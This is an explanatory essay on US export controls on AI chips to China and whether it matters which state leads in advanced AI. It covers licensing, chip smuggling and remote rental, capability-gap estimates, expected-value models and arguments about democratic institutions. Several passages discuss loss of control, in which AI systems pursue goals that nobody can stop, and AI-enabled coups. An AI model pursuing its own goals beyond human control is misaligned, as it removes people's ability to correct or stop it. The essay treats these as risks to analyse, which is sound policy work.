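# Does it matter which state controls advanced AI? Institutions, incentives and restrictions on computing power

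## What does it mean for a state to control advanced AI?

American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems. Since October 2022, the United States government has limited the sale of the most advanced AI chips to China. Supporters of the limits often argue that AI will become very powerful and that the American government, or democracies in general, would hold that power more responsibly than the Chinese government would. Some critics reject this view, while others accept it but doubt that withholding chips helps. To follow the dispute, readers need some idea of what the chips do, what a government can forbid, and whom people mean when they speak of "America" or "China" controlling AI.

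### Why advanced AI takes so many chips

A frontier AI system is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its time, such as OpenAI's GPT models or those of the Chinese company DeepSeek. Developers train a model by passing huge amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its parameters (also called weights), the billions of internal numbers that determine its answers. Training a model and running it each time someone uses it both require processing power, usually called compute.

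Chips became a matter of foreign policy because training advanced AI takes so many of them. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10^25 arithmetic operations to train GPT-4, its leading model of 2023. An H100, for some years the standard AI chip of the American company Nvidia, performs at best about 10^15 operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At that rate, one chip would need some 1,700 years to train GPT-4, and five thousand together would need about four months. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) accordingly notes that frontier training requires many thousands of advanced chips.

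Few firms can design or manufacture advanced AI chips. Nvidia and AMD design chips in the United States, and Google and Amazon design their own. TSMC in Taiwan and Samsung in South Korea manufacture the chips, and they depend on printing machines from the Dutch firm ASML. China has no access to the most advanced of these machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and its firms cannot yet make the necessary high-bandwidth memory at scale. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy essay from the American company that makes the Claude models, cites an estimate that the Chinese firm Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027.

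Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and calls for tighter controls, so its figures are worth checking against another source. Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research organisation GovAI, thinks that Washington exaggerates the Chinese threat. But in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian agrees with Anthropic that the supply of advanced chips and memory holds Chinese developers back, even though China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States.

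### What an export licence covers, and what gets round it

An export licence is a government's permission for a particular sale or transfer abroad. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, an office of the Commerce Department, decides which goods need one. Its rules still apply after the goods leave the country, so a firm in Singapore that resells an American chip may need a licence too. The bureau's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) covers advanced chips, the computers that contain them and the equipment for making them. The controls apply only to the most advanced chips, according to CBS News' *After Nvidia scandal, Commerce Department moves to curb remote access*.

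A licence requirement can still allow exports, depending on how officials review applications. Most applications will fail under a presumption of denial, but many may succeed if officials review them case by case. In its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the Bureau kept the licence requirement for some chip sales to China but moved them from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

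How this system applies to models themselves is unsettled. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) added the first control on the weights of certain advanced models, but the government never enforced it and has since withdrawn it. In June 2026 the Commerce Department instead issued an "is informed" letter, which officials use to tell a company directly that it needs a licence. The department treated even remote use of a model, where the customer sends queries and never receives the weights, as a release of controlled technology. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) objected that the statute covers information necessary to develop, produce or use another controlled item, and that the letter names no such item.

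Chips reach Chinese developers despite the rules, partly through smuggling. Federal prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting servers worth $2.5 billion to China, a case that Anthropic cites as evidence of large-scale evasion. The defendants have not been convicted, and nobody outside the trade knows the full volume.

Renting chips was simpler, and for years it looked legal. A Chinese company that could not buy a chip could pay for time on the same chip in a Malaysian data centre. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that the 2023 rule barred exports to third countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not expressly mention computing delivered as a service. The Bureau had also advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to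 the customer. According to a Financial Times report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November 2026, restricts the practice. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. A data-centre operator that later takes on such customers needs its own licence. Advanced chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil need a licence whoever the customer is, with an exception for American-owned companies. The threshold equals the full power of about 750 H100 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS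 Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), which cites TechCrunch. On the rough arithmetic above, a developer that stayed just below the threshold would need more than two years to train GPT-4.

It is unclear whether the rule will stand. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the Bureau had urged Congress to pass a law giving it power over remote access, and that it acted even though Congress did not pass one.

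Controls on chips do not stop distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American security agencies accused Chinese developers of deliberately and aggressively distilling American models. Several leading Chinese laboratories deny that they owe their progress to distillation. Distillation also requires some compute, so a shortage of chips may slow it.

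### Who holds the control

The controlling state is the one whose government can direct, restrict or stop the use of a leading system, whoever built it. In practice, the term can refer to at least four different holders of that power, and the history of the chip rules has examples of each.

A state's lasting institutions are its constitution, courts, legislature and statutes. Its government is the group of people now in office, who can quickly reverse their predecessors' policies. The American chip rules, for example, rest on a 2018 act of Congress that has stayed in force through two changes of president. Under that act, President Biden's officials published a rule on AI diffusion five days before he left office, and President Trump's officials announced its end in May 2025.

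Agencies within one government also disagree. The Commerce Department issued the November rule, but its own Bureau of Industry and Security announced in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. WilmerHale interprets that wording as a sign of disagreement over whether to issue the rule at all. A security agency with its own powerful model would also control advanced AI, and the public and much of the government could hardly observe that agency.

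The company also holds some control, because it keeps the weights on its machines and decides who may use them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave partners of its own choosing access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and link them into an attack. The Commerce Department's June letter shows how a government may try to overrule such choices. Anthropic describes Chinese laboratories as "under the jurisdiction and control" of the Communist Party, and says that the Chinese military already buys commercial systems, including DeepSeek's. Once a company publishes its weights, as several Chinese developers have done, none of the four holders can withdraw the model.

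An argument about one of these holders may not apply to another. For example, the independence of American courts is a feature of the country's lasting institutions. We can infer little from it about what a president or an agency could do with a new model in the weeks before a judge hears the case.

Which people are in charge of advanced AI is a separate question from whether anyone can control it. Barnett and Scher, who work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from AI, distinguish four dangers: loss of control, in which AI systems pursue their own goals and nobody can stop them; misuse by malicious or careless people; war between great powers; and the lock-in of a harmful order, such as a stable global dictatorship. If the American government ran a project to dominate AI development worldwide, they rate the risk of misuse as low, because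 a single owner can guard the technology closely, and the other three risks as high. They also rate the risk of loss of control as high if companies develop AI under light regulation. These ratings are the two researchers' own judgements, and they favour an international halt. But the distinction between who is in charge and whether anyone can control AI also matters to people who are less alarmed, because a government may have full legal command of a laboratory whose engineers cannot reliably steer what they have built.

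### How far apart the two countries are

The best recent estimate is that Chinese models are six to seven months behind American ones. Epoch AI, which combines many tests into a single index of capability, compared GLM-5.3, from the Beijing company Z.ai, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported the figure in late November 2026 and suggested that the gap might grow to nine months if American firms block distillation. The estimate is consistent with Epoch's finding that Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months.

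Other measures give a very different impression. Business Today's *China narrows AI gap with US to near zero, Stanford report shows* (2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index described the gap as "effectively closed" in the spring of 2026, when the best American model led by 2.7 per cent. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports that in October an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 3 per cent on the LiveBench test, where DeepSeek's newest model scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best scored 83.4. The analyst warned that such rankings shift, and only three of the top fifteen models were Chinese. Seven weeks later, the leading American model scored 65 on the firm Artificial Analysis's index and the leading Chinese model scored 47, though the firm had recently changed its method.

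The gap between two models' percentage scores on one test is a poor guide to how many months apart they are. When the best systems all score near the top of the scale, a difference of two points may represent many months of work. Estimates in months are also imprecise. Progress comes in separate releases, so the estimate depends on whether one compares the trailing model with the rival's model just above it or just below it, or draws a smooth line through both series. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the blogger scaling01, favors the smooth line. The scores are uncertain too. At the end of 2025, Epoch gave Alibaba's Qwen3-Max 145 points, with a range from 140 to 153, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 154, with a range from 151 to 159, so the ranges just overlapped. Public tests also cover only models that outsiders can use. Six to seven months is therefore a reasonable central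 estimate, give or take a few months. A single new release can shift it, and rankings change quickly. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by September.

### The argument in five steps

The usual case for withholding chips from China has five steps. Anthropic's essay gives one of the fullest versions.

1. Leading AI gives its controlling state great power. Had a Chinese laboratory built a model like Mythos Preview first, Anthropic argues, the Chinese government would have had first use of a tool for breaking into American infrastructure.
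2. Some states would use that power better than others. Authoritarian rulers have always needed people to carry out surveillance and repression, and AI might do the work for them.
3. Some states would build AI more safely. Anthropic holds that Chinese developers lag in safety practice, and that a close race tempts companies in both countries to cut corners.
4. Withholding compute changes who leads. Anthropic thinks that tighter controls, together with measures against distillation, could secure an American lead of 12 to 24 months.
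5. The gain exceeds the cost. The costs may include lost sales, a stronger push in China to make its own chips, and worse prospects for agreement between the two governments. Anthropic sees little evidence for the second of these and expects a large lead to make talks on safety easier.

An inequality shows how the steps depend on one another. Let V_A be the value of a future in which state A leads, V_B the value of one in which state B leads, Δp the amount by which withholding compute raises the probability that A leads, and C the cost of withholding it. The policy is worthwhile if

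Δp × (V_A − V_B) > C.

Step 1 is the claim that the stakes are large. Steps 2 and 3 together determine whether V_A is higher than V_B, and by how much. Step 4 is the claim that Δp is above zero, and step 5 is the claim that the left side is greater than the right. If the controls raise the chance of an American lead from 70 to 80 per cent, their expected benefit is a tenth of the difference in value between the two futures. A person can be certain that one government is far worse than the other and still oppose the controls because they think Δp is tiny or C is large. If Barnett and Scher are right that loss of control is the likely result whoever builds the most powerful systems, V_A and V_B are both very low and the difference between them shrinks.

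The formula leaves out two complications. First, withholding chips could change V_A, for instance by making the race more hostile or by giving the leader time to be careful. Second, a lead is a length of time, so someone has to decide how long is enough. Qian asked people in Washington who wanted stricter controls so that the United States would be able to slow down, and none of them had a clear answer.

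## When would it matter which state is ahead?

People who want America to win the AI race usually assume that an American system would be better for the world than a Chinese one. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked whether anyone had ever justified this assumption. CCP is the Chinese Communist Party, USG is the United States government, and AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. The question was posted in April 2025 on LessWrong, an internet forum with a long-standing interest in the dangers of AI. As a citizen of neither country, Tomás B. wanted to know what his life would be like under each system, and he did not find it obvious that he should support either side.

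He assumed for the sake of argument that an AGI would serve the national interest of the great power that built it, though he doubted this himself. The assumption is important because an AGI can serve a national interest only if somebody can control it.

### The argument that the country is irrelevant

It would not matter which state is ahead if neither could control the system it built. Developers do not yet know how to make a system far more capable than themselves reliably pursue the goals they intend, a task researchers call alignment. If neither government waits until they do, the first such system may end up with goals that neither government chose, whichever of them paid for it. Vladimir Nesov, replying to Tomás B., made roughly this case. He expected much the same range of outcomes whoever started the process, given the state of the science and the lack of will to be cautious. Another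 participant, JenniferRM, argued for the American side but conceded that the country does not matter if alignment is impossible. Mateusz, in *Counter considerations on AI arms races*, quotes a critic who calls the contest a "suicide race" because both parties lose as soon as either one finishes.

The argument requires both that loss of control is likely and that the chance of keeping control is about the same in both countries. Suppose humans had a 10 per cent chance of keeping control of an American AGI and a 5 per cent chance of keeping control of a Chinese one. Both odds are dreadful, but humanity's chances double if the American laboratory builds AGI first. If the figures were reversed, an American lead would halve them. Someone who expects disaster should therefore care a great deal about which laboratories are more careful, and less about which country has the better constitution.

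Jackson Wagner, who also replied to Tomás B., first asked whether a country's laboratories were likely to produce an obedient superintelligence, and only then what its leaders would do with one. He thought that the American laboratories left a lot to be desired and that the Chinese ones often seemed not to be thinking about the problem. He may be wrong about either, but he was right to examine the laboratories. Nesov's claim that the chances are about equal is about particular laboratories and governments, so general pessimism about AI cannot establish it.

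### A model of the choice

The inequality in the previous section gave each state's lead a single value. It helps to split that value into the chance that humans keep control and the quality of the future if they do. Let p be the chance that humans keep control, w the chance that state A leads, and A and B the values of the futures in which humans keep control and state A or state B leads. Loss of control counts as zero. Then

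Value = p × [w × A + (1 − w) × B].

(The letter p has changed its meaning. The earlier Δp was a change in the chance that state A leads, which here is a change in w.)

All the numbers that follow are illustrative. If A = 1, B = 0.4, w = 0.7 and p = 0.8, the term in brackets is 0.7 + 0.12 = 0.82, and the value is 0.8 × 0.82 = 0.656.

Now suppose that a policy, such as a stricter limit on chip sales, raises w to 0.9. The bracket rises to 0.94 and, if p stays at 0.8, the value rises from 0.656 to 0.752. But the policy may also raise or lower p. It increases the value only if p × 0.94 is greater than 0.656, so p must stay above about 0.70. The table repeats the calculation for other values of B.

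| Value of a future led by state B | Value before the policy (w = 0.7, p = 0.8) | Value after it, if p is unchanged (w = 0.9) | Level above which p must stay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.560 | 0.720 | 0.62 |
| 0.4 | 0.656 | 0.752 | 0.70 |
| 0.8 | 0.752 | 0.784 | 0.77 |

With B = 0.4, the policy can lower the probability of control by up to ten percentage points before it does more harm than good, but with B = 0.8 the limit is only about three. Even someone who thinks a future led by state B is worth no more than losing control altogether (the top row) should reject the policy if it pushes p below 0.62. But a policy that raises both p and w is worthwhile even if the two governments are equally good, provided its other drawbacks are small.

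In this model, the argument for irrelevance is still partly right, because the benefit of raising w is p × (change in w) × (A − B), which shrinks as p shrinks. With B = 0.4 and p = 0.8, raising w from 0.7 to 0.9 gives a benefit of 0.096. With p = 0.1, the benefit is 0.012, and a fall in p of little more than one percentage point would cancel it. Someone who believes p is low can therefore consistently think one government much worse than the other and still put nearly all their effort into raising p.

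### What goes into A and B

A and B are averages over a range of possible outcomes. In the LessWrong discussion, robo warned against treating countries as single points, since people and organisations differ more within a country than countries differ from each other. An American lead could put AI in the hands of any of several presidents, agencies or companies. If there is a 60 per cent chance of a government worth 1 and a 40 per cent chance of a government worth 0.3, then A is 0.72. Someone who calculates A from the best American government they can remember will overstate the case for an American lead.

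The values of A and B also depend on who is judging, so an American and a Nigerian could agree on every fact and still choose different numbers. A participant called Afterimage thought that Americans would clearly be better off if America won, but had trouble seeing a good outcome for people outside both countries under either one's present leaders.

They also depend on what we measure. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay by a non-American writer, tentatively predicts that the average person in a future run by the Chinese Communist Party would be fairly well off. It also predicts that this future would miss most of what a freer society could achieve through further moral progress, a loss that could be enormous if civilisation spread across space. On this forecast, B is close to A if we measure average welfare, but may be a small fraction of A if we measure against the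 best that humanity could do.

Counting loss of control as zero is also a substantive choice. Some people fear outcomes worse than extinction, such as a permanent tyranny that inflicts suffering on a huge scale. If A = 1, B = −1 and w = 0.4, the term in brackets is −0.2. Any increase in p then makes the expected outcome worse, because humans who keep control are more likely than not to use it to run the tyranny. Anyone who holds this view must believe that state B's rule would be worse than no human future, and that it is likely enough or terrible enough to outweigh the good that might come from a lead for state A. Those who expect life under state B only to be poorer and less free should give B a positive value.

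### When the worse government is the better bet

So far p has been the same whoever leads. If it differs, the formula becomes

Value = w × p_A × A + (1 − w) × p_B × B,

where p_A is the chance that humans keep control if state A leads and p_B the chance if state B does. Let A = 1 and p_A = 0.5, while B = 0.7 and p_B = 0.8. A lead for state A is worth 0.50, and a lead for state B is worth 0.56. The state with the worse values is the better bet, because it is more careful. To reverse the result, state A would have to raise its chance of keeping control above 0.56.

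Whether real countries fit this description is an empirical question. In the replies to Tomás B., MattJ suggested that autocrats might restrict AI more tightly because they fear any rival power, and GeneSmith answered that the Soviet Union had taken great risks with biological weapons. In *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, the author expects a Chinese lead to lower both the quality of the future and the chance of reaching it safely, although central control might reduce racing among Chinese developers. One reader still leaned slightly towards the Chinese future, but thought both futures incredibly risky.

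If one country would be only slightly safer, getting it ahead justifies only a small added risk. R S, a participant, complained that people argue over whether American AI would be safer but don't ask how much safer. R S imagined a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe with the United States ahead and 22 per cent with China ahead. If the two futures are otherwise equally good and a national effort raises the chance of an American lead from 70 to 90 per cent, the overall risk of catastrophe falls from 17.1 to 15.7 per cent. But if the effort also makes AI development more reckless in both countries, and adds more than 1.4 percentage points to the risk whichever country leads, it raises the overall risk.

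### A longer or a shorter Chinese delay

In the highest-rated reply to *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, Erich Grunewald favoured the United States, partly for its greater openness and its checks on power. But he also pointed out that people very rarely choose between AGI in the United States and AGI in China. He considered it more accurate, though still flawed, to describe the choice as whether China reaches AGI 6 to 12 months after the United States or 3 to 6 months after.

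In both of Grunewald's cases the United States gets AGI first and China gets it too, so withholding chips delays China by a few months. Those months matter only if the leader can do something with the longer head start that it could not have done with the shorter one. The midpoints of his ranges are 4½ and 9 months. Suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that the leader needs a head start somewhere between the two to settle the outcome in its favour, and that a future settled by state A is worth 1 and a shared future 0.7. Before allowing for p, the longer delay is worth 0.2 × (1 − 0.7) = 0.06. If the choice were simply between the two countries, with A = 1 and B = 0.4, the stakes would be 0.6, ten times as high.

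The delay could have other uses. Defenders could repair vulnerable software before a hostile government has the same tools, and the leading state could spend the time on safety. But an advocate of chip controls has to name such a use and say how many months it takes. Epoch AI estimates the present gap at six to seven months, while Graylin estimates two to three in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. Graylin spent 35 years helping American companies build technology businesses in China and opposes broad chip controls, so he is not neutral. He also notes that the American military can take more than 12 months to certify a model for its more secure systems. If certification took that long in an emergency, a six-month lead would end before the armed forces could use it, although the government might well skip the procedure.

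Grunewald's picture also affects the chance of keeping control. If both countries build AGI within a year of each other, and a failure in either could spread to the whole world, humanity keeps control only if both countries do. With R S's figures, and if the two risks are independent, the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.78, or about 66 per cent, which is lower than either country's chance alone. Coming first protects the United States from Chinese mistakes only if it uses its lead to stop China, persuade it to wait, help it to build safely or defend against what China builds.

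### If no state gains a decisive advantage

The model so far rests on the assumption that the leading state shapes the future. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) quotes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of the superiority this requires: advantages "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". The former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner asserts in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his series Situational Awareness, that superintelligence will bring a decisive economic and military advantage. Mateusz separates four claims in arguments of this kind: that such an AI is possible in principle, that it would be good for the United States to have it first, that the United States can build it soon enough, and that racing for it remains the best plan once rivals have reacted. Tomás B. questioned only whether American dominance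 would be good. Someone who thinks it would be good can still reject the race if one of the other claims is false.

Let d be the chance that the leader gains a decisive advantage, and S the value of a future in which nobody does and humans keep control. Then

Value = p × {d × [w × A + (1 − w) × B] + (1 − d) × S}.

If S = 0.7 and d = 0.1 in the first example, where A = 1 and B = 0.4, a policy that raises w from 0.7 to 0.9 is worthwhile only if p stays above about 0.79. The policy can therefore lower the probability of control by little more than one percentage point and still be worthwhile, compared with ten points when the leader was certain to dominate.

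The political scientist James Fearon argues in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that d is small because of nuclear weapons. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear forces make it very dangerous to invade. To escape this danger, a state with AGI would need to either destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons at once or build an almost perfect defence.

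To carry out a disarming strike, a state would have to find its rival's submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stockpiles all at once. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody can rehearse. Meanwhile, the rival could add decoys, cut its command systems off from outside networks, or smuggle small bombs into the attacker's cities, all without AGI. Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side wins, and a nuclear crisis to an auction, where the result also depends on how much risk each side will accept.

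The argument is persuasive about conquest, but it does not cover everything a lead might bring. Fearon accepts that the first state to use AGI well might seize territory that its opponent does not consider vital. He has no considered view on AI systems that act against everyone. A nuclear arsenal also cannot stop a rival's economy from growing. Forethought's essay, which its author calls speculative, explores whether the leading country could produce so much more than everyone else that it dominated the world without attacking anyone.

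*Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, models how this might happen. The model tracks the gaps between two economies in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it and how much hardware they have. Better AI leads to wider use, wider use generates experience that improves the AI, and the profits pay for more hardware. Imitation and the slow pace of investment counteract this. Sytsma ran the model with thousands of combinations of assumptions. In some the follower caught up, and in others even a modest early lead grew into extreme dominance, sometimes without self-improving AI. The follower gained much more by responding while the gap was still small.

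These results inform estimates of d and of the value of a few months' delay, but not of p, because Sytsma assumes that AGI works reliably and leaves out loss of control. The model also assumes that AI can replace human workers perfectly, which favours rapid divergence. It shows that lasting dominance is possible, but its input ranges are too wide to support a precise probability.

The answer depends largely on how quickly rivals can copy the leader. Graylin expects them to copy any software advantage quickly and recalls that the American nuclear monopoly lasted only four years. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* objects that spying and the ordinary spread of ideas happen at human speed. If AI made one country's technology advance at 100 times the normal rate, leaks to its rivals would not speed up to match. Six months would then bring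 fifty years of ordinary progress, and Grunewald's choice between delays would matter enormously. If technology keeps advancing at close to its present rate, copying can keep the gap small.

Even a lead short of domination affects some people more than others. It could matter a great deal in Taiwan, and any country that bargains with the leader may have to accept worse terms. It matters less to people oppressed by their own government, because a state does not need the world's best AI to watch its own population. A system that is a year behind may be good enough. Restricting chips might still hinder such a government by limiting how many systems it can run, whichever state is ahead.

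A larger advantage would make the choice between A and B seem to matter more, but a decisive one would also weaken the usual reason for expecting A to be higher than B, which is that democratic institutions restrain the people in power. Fearon remarks that if AGI really conferred godlike powers, no system of accountability would be secure enough to trust even one's own government with them. A participant called sanyer made a similar point to Tomás B., that whichever group controlled a superintelligence inside a democracy would also gain a decisive advantage over everyone else in that country, including the courts and the voters.

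## Why might a democracy be a safer holder of powerful AI?

People who would trust a democracy with powerful AI mostly trust its institutions, whatever they think of the politicians in office. They argue that the need for human helpers has always limited what tyrants could do, and that powerful AI removes this need. In a democracy, they say, elections, courts and a free press still limit the government, news of mistakes reaches people who can act on it, and voters can remove bad leaders before those leaders make their power permanent.

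Aschenbrenner's main argument is that a dictator could use advanced AI to make his rule permanent. In Situational Awareness, he imagines a dictator with millions of perfectly obedient robotic police, and AI systems that assess every citizen for dissent with near-perfect lie detection. Nobody could then mount a coup or a rebellion. Aschenbrenner says he prefers democracy not only because he believes Western values are better, but also because he does not know which values are right and wants institutions that can correct their errors.

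In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, saw no strong reason to think that AI would favour democracy by default. If anything, he expected it to help autocrats by improving propaganda and surveillance. He therefore proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, block its rivals' supply and share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Amodei writes that the tools he fears most are autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and AI advice on strategy. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the most worrying possible holder of such tools and democracies with advanced AI as the second most worrying, ahead of other undemocratic states with large data centres and of AI companies such as his own.

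Anthropic adds that the political system in which developers build the most advanced AI will shape the rules for its use. The company offers little evidence for this, and the internet is a discouraging precedent. Americans built much of it, yet Amodei mentions plausible theories that it has helped authoritarian governments. Anthropic also considers it important to supply AI to American defence and intelligence agencies, so it stands to gain if readers accept the argument.

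### Rulers who need no helpers

Amodei points out that the people who carry out an autocrat's orders are often less inhumane than the autocrat would like. In August 1991, for example, hard-line Soviet officials sent tanks into Moscow and tried to take over the government. The KGB's elite Alpha unit refused an order to storm the building where the plotters' opponents had gathered, and the coup collapsed within three days. Armed drones under the plotters' control would have carried out the order.

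The people around a dictator are also the most likely to remove him. In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Coups removed 205 of them, about two-thirds, while popular uprisings removed 32. A dictator whose forces always obeyed him would have little to fear from either. Coups have seldom brought freedom, because they usually install another authoritarian ruler, but they do keep one person's plans from lasting forever.

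AI already seems to help at least one authoritarian government contain protest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) compared local unrest in China with government purchases of facial-recognition technology. According to ScienceBlog's *MIT study reveals how AI helps China's authoritarian regime stay in control*, they used 9,267 episodes of unrest between 2014 and 2020, drawn from a large database of news reports, and nearly 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. They found that local authorities bought more facial recognition after unrest in their area.

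The economists found it harder to establish whether the purchases worked, because the places with the most protest also tend to buy the most equipment. MIT News' *How AI-tocracy emerges* describes how they got round this by using the weather, which affects whether people go out to protest. In areas that had already invested heavily in facial recognition, weather that favoured protest led to less unrest than it did elsewhere.

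The technology firms that won contracts also gained, producing about 49 per cent more software products in the two years afterwards than they had before. Beraja and colleagues detected no harm to AI firms without contracts. Government spending on political control therefore paid for innovation, which may in turn produce better tools of control. A democracy cannot count on repression to hold back its rivals' innovation, although economists have usually expected authoritarian rule to do so. *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* (2021) recounts that expectation but argues that data from state surveillance could help Chinese AI research.

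*AI-tocracy* is good evidence that AI can make human enforcers more effective, but weaker evidence that AI will replace them, because officers still have to arrest the protesters whom facial recognition identifies. Areas with more cameras may also have had more police or stricter officials, and the weather comparison cannot entirely rule out this possibility. The economists did not study a democracy, so they could not tell whether the same cameras would have deterred protest in one.

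Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders in established democracies could also replace soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal only to them. Amodei accepts that a leader might get round a democracy's safeguards against turning the army or the intelligence services on its own citizens, because AI tools need so few operators. He would ban mass domestic surveillance and propaganda, and he suggests that branches of government other than the executive should help to oversee autonomous weapons. His trust in democracies therefore depends on their adopting limits that some of them still lack.

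### The people a leader has to please

Selectorate theory explains why democratic leaders might treat the public better than dictators do even if both are equally selfish. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set it out in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Every leader needs the backing of a winning coalition to stay in office. Its members come from the selectorate, the larger group of people with some say in who rules. The winning coalition may be a few hundred officers in a military dictatorship and many millions of voters in a democracy.

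Suppose a leader has $1 billion to spend and wants only to keep the backing of the coalition that keeps them in power. The money comes to $1 million each if the coalition is 1,000 officers and officials, but $50 each if it is 20 million voters. If spending the same sum on clean water would be worth $200 to every person in the country, the officers and officials would prefer the cash and the voters would prefer the water. In this example, the leader does better by providing clean water once the coalition has more than 5 million members, because each member's share of the cash would be less than $200.

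A small coalition drawn from a large selectorate is also easier to keep loyal. If a dictator relies on 1,000 people out of a ruling party of 10 million, a supporter who helps a challenger take power has perhaps a 1 in 10,000 chance of a place in the new coalition. If a leader needs half of all voters, the chance is 1 in 2. Supporters of a democratic leader risk little by deserting, so the leader has to keep earning their support.

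Political scientists disagree about how well the evidence fits the theory. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone (2008) reanalysed the original statistics and found that many of the results no longer held once they controlled properly for democracy itself, so something else about democracy, such as a free press, may make leaders serve the public. The theory's proponents replied with new tests that they took as support.

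If the size of the coalition matters, AI widens the difference between dictatorships and democracies. A dictator who replaced 900 of those 1,000 officers and officials with machines could pay the remaining 100 people $10 million each and ignore everybody else. In a democracy, electoral law sets the size of the coalition, and AI cannot reduce it as long as the people who enforce the law respect election results.

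Amodei also worries about ordinary citizens' economic leverage, because he thinks democracy ultimately depends on the economy being unable to run without them. A government that drew its income from automated data centres would have less to fear from a strike or a refusal to pay taxes. Oil is a rough precedent. The political scientist Michael Ross found in 2001 that oil wealth tends to hinder democracy, although later researchers have disputed how large the effect is. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one. If AI wealth works the same way, it should do less damage in a country whose institutions are already strong.

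### Bad news and the next election

The economist Amartya Sen argued in *Development as Freedom* (1999) that no famine had ever occurred in a functioning democracy. Newspapers and opposition parties publicise shortages, and a government that faces an election has a strong reason to respond. China lacked these checks during its famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed tens of millions of people. Local officials reported harvests far larger than the real ones, and the state requisitioned grain based on those reports.

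AI could tempt an autocrat to believe he can learn what his subjects think without free elections or open debate. *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, predicts that it will mislead him, because people who censor themselves produce misleading data, and a system trained on those data may confirm his mistakes. The article also argues that AI damages feedback in democracies by spreading disinformation and reinforcing existing prejudices. Democracies may keep their advantage in hearing bad news, but it could become smaller.

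Even accurate news helps only if somebody can act on it in time. If an American administration gained a dangerous new capability at a random point in its four-year term, the next presidential election would be two years away on average, with a one in eight chance of being within six months. Voters would have several chances to change course if AI took a decade to transform a country's power, but probably none if it took six months and the work was secret. Parliaments and courts can act much faster than voters if they know what is happening.

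### What two governments did with biological weapons

In November 1969, President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the destruction of American stocks. Journalists and members of Congress had been questioning the army's chemical and biological programmes, especially after nerve agent from a test site in Utah apparently killed about 6,000 sheep in 1968. Nixon's advisers also thought that biological weapons added little to a nuclear arsenal and that their spread would mainly help weaker enemies.

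The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons, then secretly expanded its weapons programme to tens of thousands of workers. In 1979, anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk. The biologist Matthew Meselson and colleagues later traced at least 66 deaths, most among people who had been in a narrow zone downwind. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and the Russian government did not admit the military's responsibility until 1992.

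The comparison fits the case for democracy well. In the country with a free press and an independent legislature, outsiders learned about a dangerous programme and the government stopped it, while the country without them continued its work even after a fatal accident.

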